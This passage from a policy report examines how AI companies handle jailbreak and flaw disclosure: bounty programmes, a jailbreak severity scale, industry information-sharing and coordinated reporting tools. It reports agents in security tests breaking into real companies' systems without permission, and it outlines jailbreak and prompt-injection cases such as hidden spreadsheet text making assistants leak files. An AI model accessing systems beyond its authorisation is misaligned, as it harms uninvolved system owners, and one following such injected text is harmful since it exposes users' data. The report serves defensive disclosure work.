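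The last point, however, supports telling the competitor. A rival's security team is no more likely than the finder to want the jailbreak made public, and only the rival can protect its own model. If each party has a 2% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, telling five companies instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 2% to about 10%. That increase is serious when the secret concerns biological weapons, but telling only one company leaves a working jailbreak available on up to four other models. An NDA with an exception for affected vendors would keep nearly all of the benefit of secrecy.

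Unlike companies that ask finders for secrecy, Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. Its reason, quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A bounty that promises a quick repair would therefore mislead finders, and Google might receive thousands of reports about slightly different prompts. It prefers reports through the product itself, where large numbers of them might reveal trends.

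This makes sense when someone has persuaded a chatbot to be rude, but much less sense for a universal jailbreak that helps with weapons. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's product forms, they found no way to describe a method rather than a particular reply, or to track a report. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, but the harm extends beyond the session if the user follows the chatbot's instructions. Google could keep ordinary content complaints where they are and open a separate channel for the small number of jailbreaks that enable serious harm.

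### What changed after the suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive security work, but had much stronger safeguards. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around them. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also makes its own, so it was both a partner and a competitor.

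The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* for Amazon's role. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

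Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code. It therefore classed the jailbreak as minor.

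Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The fix took less than three weeks, which counts against Google's view that such fixes need long-term work. It also made the model refuse harmless coding requests more often. Like OpenAI's filter for ChatGPT's memorised text, it stopped one technique without making the model immune to others.

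The same announcement introduced a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and share the jailbreak with other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels 24 hours a day for jailbreak reports.

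Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this programme is so much more open than the one for biological threats, and the timing supports them. But the two subjects also differ. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a piece of software, the software's maker can repair it, whereas there is no similar repair for published instructions on making a pathogen. That could justify stricter limits on publication for biological threats, though not a ban on warning another AI company.

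### How the severity scale grades a report

The dispute over Fable 5 lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

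Anthropic scores a report on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | It works at once with little skill |
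| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret | It is already public |

The grader starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the grader rates the report CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The grader may raise this level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and a second jailbreak that makes the first one worse.

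Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The date of a report can also change its grade. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j. In December 2021, before any other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same reply from the model would be graded CJS-0.

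Amazon's report would probably have been graded CJS-0 or CJS-1 under this method, because the other models Anthropic tested could do the same work. A government that had seen that grade might have acted differently, but it would have had to trust Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low score.

The scale has a weakness for jailbreaks that affect several companies, because none of the four criteria counts the vendors. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws that Mozilla started, does count them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

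score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F)

where V is the share of tested vendors affected, M is the share of models, S is the share of harmful subjects for which the jailbreak works, and F is the average quality of the harmful replies. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95. If it affected only one vendor and two models, it would score 5.2.

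A jailbreak could get a lower grade on Anthropic's scale because it also works on other companies' models. Capability gain depends on what an attacker could do with other widely available tools, including rival models. If one jailbreak unlocks the same dangerous skill in five companies' models, and each company counts the other four jailbroken models as existing tools, all five could report a small capability gain. The companies could prevent this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what rival models do when their safeguards work.

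Scoring discoverability creates a smaller problem, because a jailbreak scores lower if its finder keeps it secret than if they post it online. This is a fair measure of immediate danger, but if companies use the score to decide which reports to answer first, a discreet finder may wait longer. The difference would matter more if Anthropic's programme, which currently pays nothing, started paying according to the score.

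The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that severity also depends on where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, and a single score from the model's developer can't reflect that difference. The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies it grades, and would prefer one run by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The newsletter's writer helped to found OWASP's scoring system for AI flaws, which is at version 0.8, and so has a stake in the choice.

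Anthropic does not name OpenAI, Meta or xAI among the companies drafting the CJS scale, so a jailbreak that works on all their models could still get a different grade from each company. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI also belongs, proposed a rating system with similar criteria.

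## Direct exchange between rival companies

Six competing AI companies have agreed in writing to warn one another about flaws and threats, so they need not rely on outsiders for warnings. The exchange is confidential, which makes it hard to tell how well it works. The companies' public record in 2026 is mixed. Four of the six made separate announcements, spread over seven weeks, about the results of one supplier's mistake. But OpenAI spent two months helping other organisations prepare for the release of fixes to PHP, a programming language used by much of the web.

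### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies. Since it launched in July 2023, its job has included setting up secure ways to share safety information. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement is open only to members and covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

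| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, misleading inputs, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, models that act autonomously |

The agreement also limits how a company may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all concerning safety or security, including improving safeguards, testing models and repairing flaws in the recipient's own systems. A member that learns how a jailbreak defeats a rival's model may use the information to protect its own model, but presumably not to win over the rival's customers.

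Members have used the agreement, but only the Frontier Model Forum has described how. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could be either innocent or dangerous. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but it does not say how many reports members made, what flaws they found or how quickly anyone acted. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how it will be enforced.

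In the most specific example, which predates the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. It did the same for OpenAI's reports on malicious users. This is close to what FIRST recommends for vendors at the same level of the supply chain. But both companies were publishing this work anyway, so these examples don't show whether a company would share a flaw it would prefer to keep quiet.

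A more obvious limit is that the exchange covers only Forum members. Three of the eight services that CERT/CC's 2025 note on jailbreaks listed as vulnerable belonged to non-members Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. Six of the 11 providers tested for Whisper Leak were also non-members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but in May 2026 the exchange was still a pilot among its six members.

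The Forum also limits the exchange to severe risks that are specific to the most advanced AI, arguing that a broader one would make useful warnings hard to pick out. A leak through the size of encrypted packets is serious for a dissident, but it may not qualify because it comes from how a server delivers text rather than from what the model can do. The Forum's published descriptions include no deadline for passing on a discovery or fixing a flaw. Because the agreement is voluntary, it probably works best when the company with the information also gains from sharing it.

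### Sharing about attempts to copy models

AI companies all benefit from sharing descriptions of distillation attempts, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a copy of it. If OpenAI detects someone doing this through thousands of accounts, that person may try Anthropic or Google next.

The article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the three companies announced in April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods and information about violations of their terms through the Forum. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes the same cooperation. Both accounts are second-hand. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, gave them some support in June when he told a congressional subcommittee that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, but *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026)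 does not describe any exchange on the subject. The sharing very likely takes place, but its extent is unknown.

Meserole justified action against unauthorised distillation on safety grounds, since a copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the companies are also protecting their investment. The encrypted-reasoning case suggests that even a shared interest in preventing distillation does not always lead to a quick fix. Google's models still had that weakness, which made distillation easier, more than a month after Green published it. Either nobody warned Google through the Forum, or the warning did not lead to a prompt change.

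### What competition law allows

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals share their prices, costs or launch plans, each can compete less aggressively without making an explicit deal. A court may treat such an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement, or as unlawful in itself if it harms competition.

Sharing technical information about attacks usually carries less antitrust risk than sharing business information, because it does little to help companies coordinate their prices or products. If OpenAI tells Google that a certain input gets past a filter, Google does not learn what OpenAI will charge next year. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

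The distinction is less clear for AI companies than for two banks comparing malicious emails. A report on a jailbreak could reveal the abilities of a model that its developer has not yet released. Information about distillation may identify customers, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott. Rivals can readily justify an embargo on publishing the details of a flaw until an agreed date, but agreeing that none of them will protect customers before then would limit competition on security.

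The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, and its list of permitted uses presumably serves this purpose. But Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control laws allow, so the members' lawyers are probably still unsure whether some exchanges are legal.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets private companies share threat information with the government and each other. Companies can exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. An indicator can be a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing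 personal information unrelated to the threat. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

The Act fits ordinary software flaws well. It would very probably have covered a warning from Meta to Nvidia about the unsafe messaging code in Llama Stack. Jailbreaks fit less well, because the Act defines a threat by its effect on the security of a computer system or the information in it. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon endangers the public, but the company's servers may be working normally. The definition also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which may describe some distillation. Sharing information about these jailbreaks or distillation may still be lawful, but the companies would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

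### Whether the 2015 Act is in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again.

Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025, revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again on 30 January 2026 and renewed it on 3 February. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, that renewal was retroactive to the first expiry, so companies that had kept sharing in the meantime regained their protection. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

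DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that industry groups want the protection to last until 2035. The Trump administration also supports a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Paul is due to leave the post when Democrats take control of the Senate next year.

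A lapse removes a guaranteed defence for sharing but does not make sharing illegal. After the 2025 expiry, Mondaq warned that the uncertainty could discourage companies from sharing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. A lapse could delay the exchange of details about a flaw under embargo, because lawyers who approved the exchange in November might want to review it again in mid-December, when engineers at several companies may be waiting for those details.

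### Four announcements about Irregular's tests

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of real companies and services during some of Irregular's tests.

The cause was a mistake in the test environment. CTech describes a single scenario in which a model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's database. The name Irregular's engineers invented for the company matched a real internet domain. Some test environments also had internet access by accident, so models attacked real targets in a small fraction of runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of name to human oversight.

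The four companies told the public at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 23 July | OpenAI discloses that two of its agents had accessed the servers of the AI company Hugging Face without permission |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own test records and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
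| Late July | Irregular tells the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 5 August | OpenAI publishes its account, and Meta's incident also becomes public |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

The July dates for the review come from Anthropic's statement. Willison (2026) quotes the post in which OpenAI blames a misconfigured test environment and the coincidence of names. The date for Meta comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Google's statement came from Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one run and, in two others, used login details it had found in public code.

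*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that all four companies' incidents had the same cause and that it had told the companies in late July. Anthropic says it notified Irregular, not the other way round. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's message led Irregular to check its other customers' tests, but Irregular has not clearly said that this happened.

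Google explained its timing by saying it did not think the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Adkins said Google had made sure the three affected companies knew and had worked with the testing partner to change its procedures. Google also said the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real, had done no damage and had not shown misalignment, which means pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic apparently started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. It published three days after notifying the affected organisations, although it had managed to reach only two of them.

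The rules for disclosing product flaws apply only partly here, because the incident happened at a shared supplier. Customers of Claude and Gemini had nothing to patch. Once Irregular had closed the test environments off from the internet, an embargo would have protected nobody. Anthropic's announcement did not give attackers a way into Google's products. A prompt warning mattered most to the owners of the systems that the models had entered.

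Google's reasoning is therefore more defensible than it would be for a product flaw. Its rivals and Irregular had already explained the cause by August, so Google's silence did not stop other companies from learning how to avoid the mistake, but it did hide the extent of the problem. Constantin argues that four independent failures would have suggested an alarming problem with the models, whereas one badly configured test environment mainly raises questions about how AI companies supervise a supplier. For seven weeks, the public lacked some of the evidence needed to choose between these explanations.

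A joint announcement could have delayed Anthropic, which published six days after finding its incidents. Irregular could have avoided this problem by immediately stating how many developers were affected, without naming them. It published its account in August, but the public learned of Google's involvement only in September. Irregular's contracts may well have required it to let customers disclose the incidents first.

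All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. In a May paper, the Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and less serious incidents that do not meet the threshold for a formal report, a description that fits this case. None of the four companies has said that they shared information about it through the Forum. One company's public disclosure prompted a rival to check its own records, and the rival found three incidents the next day. The original tests had taken place in May, so the companies had about two months in which they could have prompted the same check through private channels.

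### The PHP response

PHP runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. In August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. Calif was taking part in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its models for security work. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, independently found and reported the same flaw and another one.

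PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes and managed the release. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort in which OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research, technical support and coordination so that protections would be ready before the flaws became public. Cloudflare, for example, can block some attacks on a website before its owner installs a fix.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, calls the search for the flaws a model of cooperation in some ways, but writes that the process broke down at the moment of release. On 21 October, companies around the world hurried to install the patches. Many websites had already gone offline as a precaution, so word that something serious was coming had evidently spread before the patches appeared.

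Two security companies found the same flaw within about two months, which also supports the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced. A longer embargo would have given an attacker more time to find it too.

OpenAI drew on its experience to propose a procedure for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the procedure's five stages, most of which have a rough equivalent for AI products.

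| Stage | In widely used software | Equivalent for a flaw in rival AI products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers and partners test the fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it | Each vendor writes its own fix and tries variants of the attack against it |
| 2. Early preparation | Selected distributors, web hosts and security companies get a head start | Cloud companies that host the models prepare, as do services that relay requests |
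| 3. Government | Responders inform national authorities and foreign partners | Mainly useful for jailbreaks that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks |
| 4. Wider notice | Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators | Vendors tell the companies that build products on their models |
| 5. Release and support | Responders publish guidance and help people install the patch | Vendors publish an advisory that tells users what to check or replace |

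Telling a few organisations first and the rest later lowers the risk of a leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking in each month that it knows the secret. If 35 organisations know for two months, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. If five know for the full two months and the other 30 learn only in the last week, the combined time falls from 70 months to about 17.5, and the chance of a leak falls to about 30%. However, most of the 35 then have only a week to prepare.

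### What would carry over to AI products

OpenAI's procedure is easiest to apply to shared code, because a shared project has maintainers who can decide whom to tell first. The procedure's first stage includes a search for related flaws, which might have found the unsafe messaging code in rival inference servers before Meta published its fix. The Model Context Protocol's security policy already calls for a similar search.

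When each company has built the same flaw into its own product, no one has the role that maintainers have for shared software. OpenAI could lead the PHP response without much suspicion because it does not sell a competing programming language. If it led the response to a flaw in chatbots, it would decide when Anthropic and Google learned of a danger to their customers, possibly after it had protected its own customers. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC would be a better choice. The Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the response among its six members, but someone else would have to notify xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

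OpenAI's rules for early access are still useful. OpenAI considers whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep sensitive information safe, and it promises to apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. If the same rules were applied to rivals, every major company with a vulnerable model would hear about the flaw on the same day, which did not happen in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case.

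The procedure also allows the schedule to change if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or a public patch reveals it. The last condition would have applied to the browser assistants, since the Chrome flaw became public before Microsoft fixed Edge. Stage two also has a precedent in AI, where Cloudflare added padding to competitors' streamed replies.

The last stage for the PHP flaws was to tell everyone and help them install the fix. This stage would change AI companies' habits the most, because the vendors appear to have published no advisory for either Comment and Control or the encrypted-reasoning flaw.

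Flaws in a model's behaviour fit the procedure least well, because stage five depends on a patch that people can install. Rivals could still agree on how urgent a jailbreak is, perhaps with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and share examples for training their filters. But they could not set a date after which it would be safe to publish everything. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs covers technical flaws in its products and excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour, which go through separate channels. It also covers only flaws found outside the company's standard internal security processes. If OpenAI's own engineers found a weakness that its rivals shared, the policy would not require a public identifier, and the rivals might hear of it only if OpenAI chose to tell them.

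## Central reporting and legal duties

A finder who wants every affected company to know about a shared flaw usually has to report it to each one separately. Since 2024, researchers have proposed ways to replace these separate reports with a single one, and in 2026 they released a tool for doing so. Governments have also begun to act, but few of their measures deal with flaws shared by competing AI products.

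### CERT/CC's experience with AI flaws

CERT/CC already accepts one report and passes it to competing vendors. In the summer of 2023, its parent organisation, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, decided that AI needed a specialist team as well, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

In 2024, CERT/CC published its lessons from AI cases. One difficulty was finding the right people to warn, as it was with the vulnerable classifiers.

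The CVE system also rarely covered such flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of Cylance, a malware detector that researchers at Skylight Cyber learned to fool. CERT/CC published a note on the flaw, but the flaw never received a CVE. At the time, Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVEs that MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE system, had recognised for machine-learning systems. One concerned Proofpoint's email filter, whose scores let an outsider build a copy of the model.

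CERT/CC also depends on people knowing that it exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts did. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. McIlvenny adds that someone who finds a problem in one model does not usually check whether other vendors share it.

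### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues thought the definition of a vulnerability was part of the problem. Under the CVE system, a vulnerability must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and a chatbot can give biased or dangerous answers without doing so. They proposed a broader category, the flaw, which covers any unexpected behaviour by a model outside the purpose and limits its developer has set out.

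In their process, the developer first states the model's purpose and limits in an extended model card, a document describing the model. Someone who finds behaviour outside that purpose or those limits then reports it, and an automated check tries to reproduce it. An independent panel settles disputes. If many people use the model for something its card does not mention, the limits can be extended to include that use.

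Reports have to meet a statistical standard because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Suppose a developer states that its model answers 1% of a certain kind of question it should refuse. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one answer is 63%, so a single screenshot proves little. The chance of five or more is about 0.3%, so five would be good evidence that the true rate is higher. Cattell and colleagues make an exception for behaviour so serious that one instance is enough.

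The panel could help vendors when a finder presents an ordinary error as a scandal, and help finders when a vendor rejects a valid report by citing error rates that nobody else can check. A panel like this could have reviewed GitHub's initial dismissal of the Comment and Control report.

The process is less suited to shared flaws. Each company writes its own model card, so the same behaviour could count as a flaw in one company's product but not in a rival's. A company could also set narrow limits to avoid responsibility for foreseeable misuse, although the rule about common uses should make this harder.

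AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* described the process as mostly untested before a trial at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and a panel mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude from the event that this approach could work at scale. Ghosh helped write both papers, so this conclusion is not independent. A conference event also cannot show whether several competing companies would accept a panel's ruling against them.

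### The Disclosure Coordination Center

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a proposal from 34 authors in machine learning, law, security and policy. They wanted a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the center as a kind of public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Ruth Appel's main argument for it was that flaws often transfer between models. Shayne Longpre said people who found flaws were either emailing developers discreetly, and the flaw was never seen again, or shaming the developers on social media.

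The center would pass private warnings between companies and also keep a public record. These two jobs conflict while a flaw is unfixed, so the center would need a rule for when a private report becomes public. Companies would probably argue about that rule more than about the form.

In April 2025 the group was discussing a pilot with possible partners and planning a prototype website. In 2026 it released FLARE-AI, a tool that relies on existing bodies such as CERT/CC for coordination.

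### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Before building FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. The table compares some of the existing systems with FLARE-AI. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

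| System | Products it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
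| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems, all shown in the table, accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make a report public. Eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

A finder who reports one flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to fill in 17 or 18 required fields, compared with six in FLARE-AI. The extra fields are a small burden for someone who has spent weeks on an attack. It is harder to find the right forms, work out whether each company accepts that kind of flaw, and learn whether its terms allow the finder to tell anyone else. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that the forms could take a day or more for a flaw that affects a dozen organisations.

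Among the organizations with existing forms, only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. When several vendors share a flaw, each needs to know this immediately because it determines how long they have to prepare a fix.

Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the person who found the flaw accessed it. In the streaming cases, the same OpenAI model leaked more information through OpenAI's service than through Microsoft's, so a report with only the model's name could have gone to the wrong company.

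### One report about three companies' models

Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden in a spreadsheet can make AI assistants from three companies, A, B and C, reveal a user's other files. To report the flaw through FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether it has already harmed anyone (no), whether someone with bad intentions could use it (yes), and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (no). A yes to the last question would stop the submission and direct the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

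The other two answers make this a vulnerability report rather than an incident report, so the form includes fields for the access an attacker would need and what the attacker could gain. It also has fields for the affected systems, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, its likely effects and the researcher's plans for publication. Most of these fields are optional.

The software suggests sending the report to the developer of each model the researcher lists as affected, so this list largely determines who hears about the flaw. If the researcher never tested C's assistant, the software has no direct basis for suggesting C.

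The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper has this weakness. It lists only OpenAI's system as affected by the attack on hidden widths, which also worked on Google's models. It names OpenAI and a general flaw database as the places to disclose the flaw, so a finder who relied on that list would not have warned Google. The report also records real-world harm, although the researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data. A human coordinator would be more likely to notice either mistake.

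When the researcher finishes, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It can also convert the file to formats that CERT/CC and others use. The researcher downloads the file and chooses recipients from a list with the most likely ones already selected, which in this example are the three companies and CERT/CC.

Suppose only A has agreed to receive reports directly. A receives its copy automatically. CERT/CC's copy goes to VINCE, its case management platform, where CERT/CC staff and the AI response team review it. If they consider the case worth pursuing, they contact B and C and can issue CVEs and a public note. Otherwise, the researcher has to send the file to B and C manually.

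Company A would then have a head start on its rivals just because it had joined the scheme. The researcher could avoid this by sending the report to CERT/CC first and asking it to notify all three companies on the same day. FLARE-AI would still save the researcher from writing three different reports, but a person would do the coordination.

### What works and what is only planned

The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The launch post of 1 July 2026 is more modest.

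| Part of FLARE-AI | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Form and downloadable report | Working demonstration |
| Guide to 15 reporting systems | Available |
| Suggested list of recipients | Working demonstration |
| Connection to CERT/CC's VINCE | Built, according to Carnegie Mellon University |
| Direct delivery to other recipients | Limited to a few organisations that have agreed |
| Measured effect on reporting or repair times | Left for future research |

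OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave advice on the prototype's design, but this did not commit them to accepting its reports or fixing the flaws described in them. According to the paper, several organisations did commit to connecting their systems, but the launch post does not name those that were already receiving reports.

The evidence that FLARE-AI helps finders comes from trials in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports people have sent since launch or how many led to a fix. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and noted that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

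### Objections to a central channel

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They respond that FLARE-AI does not keep copies of reports on its server by default. Whoever finds a flaw can create and download a report, and decides who else receives it.

This removes one target, but every recipient still has a copy. The paper also describes plans to let recipients search for and retrieve reports and to send status updates to the finder. Both features seem to require a server to keep some record.

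The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be a more tempting target. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade their reports, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. It might also hold shared collections of jailbreaks for training filters. Even old jailbreaks would be worth stealing, because fixes are rarely complete. The clearinghouse could delete each report after delivering it, but then it would have no collection to share.

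Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely, and some of the databases on FLARE-AI's list exist to publicize flaws. The paper's design would give those databases only public information and reserve the technical details for developers. Even so, a finder would be wise to wait until the embargo ends before reporting an unfixed flaw to those databases.

Some vendors may fear that a third party's copy of a report will be used against them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony supporting SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, as evidence that AI companies worry about liability. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI later retreated from its support. The testimony is evidence only of a general concern about liability, not of a specific fear about copies of reports. A worried company could refuse to join FLARE-AI,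 but CERT/CC could still write to it and keep a record of the message.

However, CERT/CC cannot compel a company to reply or fix anything. Apple took four months to respond to CERT/CC about LeftoverLocals. A coordinator can pressure companies mainly because it can publish the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches. That pressure is weaker for a jailbreak that helps with weapons, because a responsible coordinator would not publish it.

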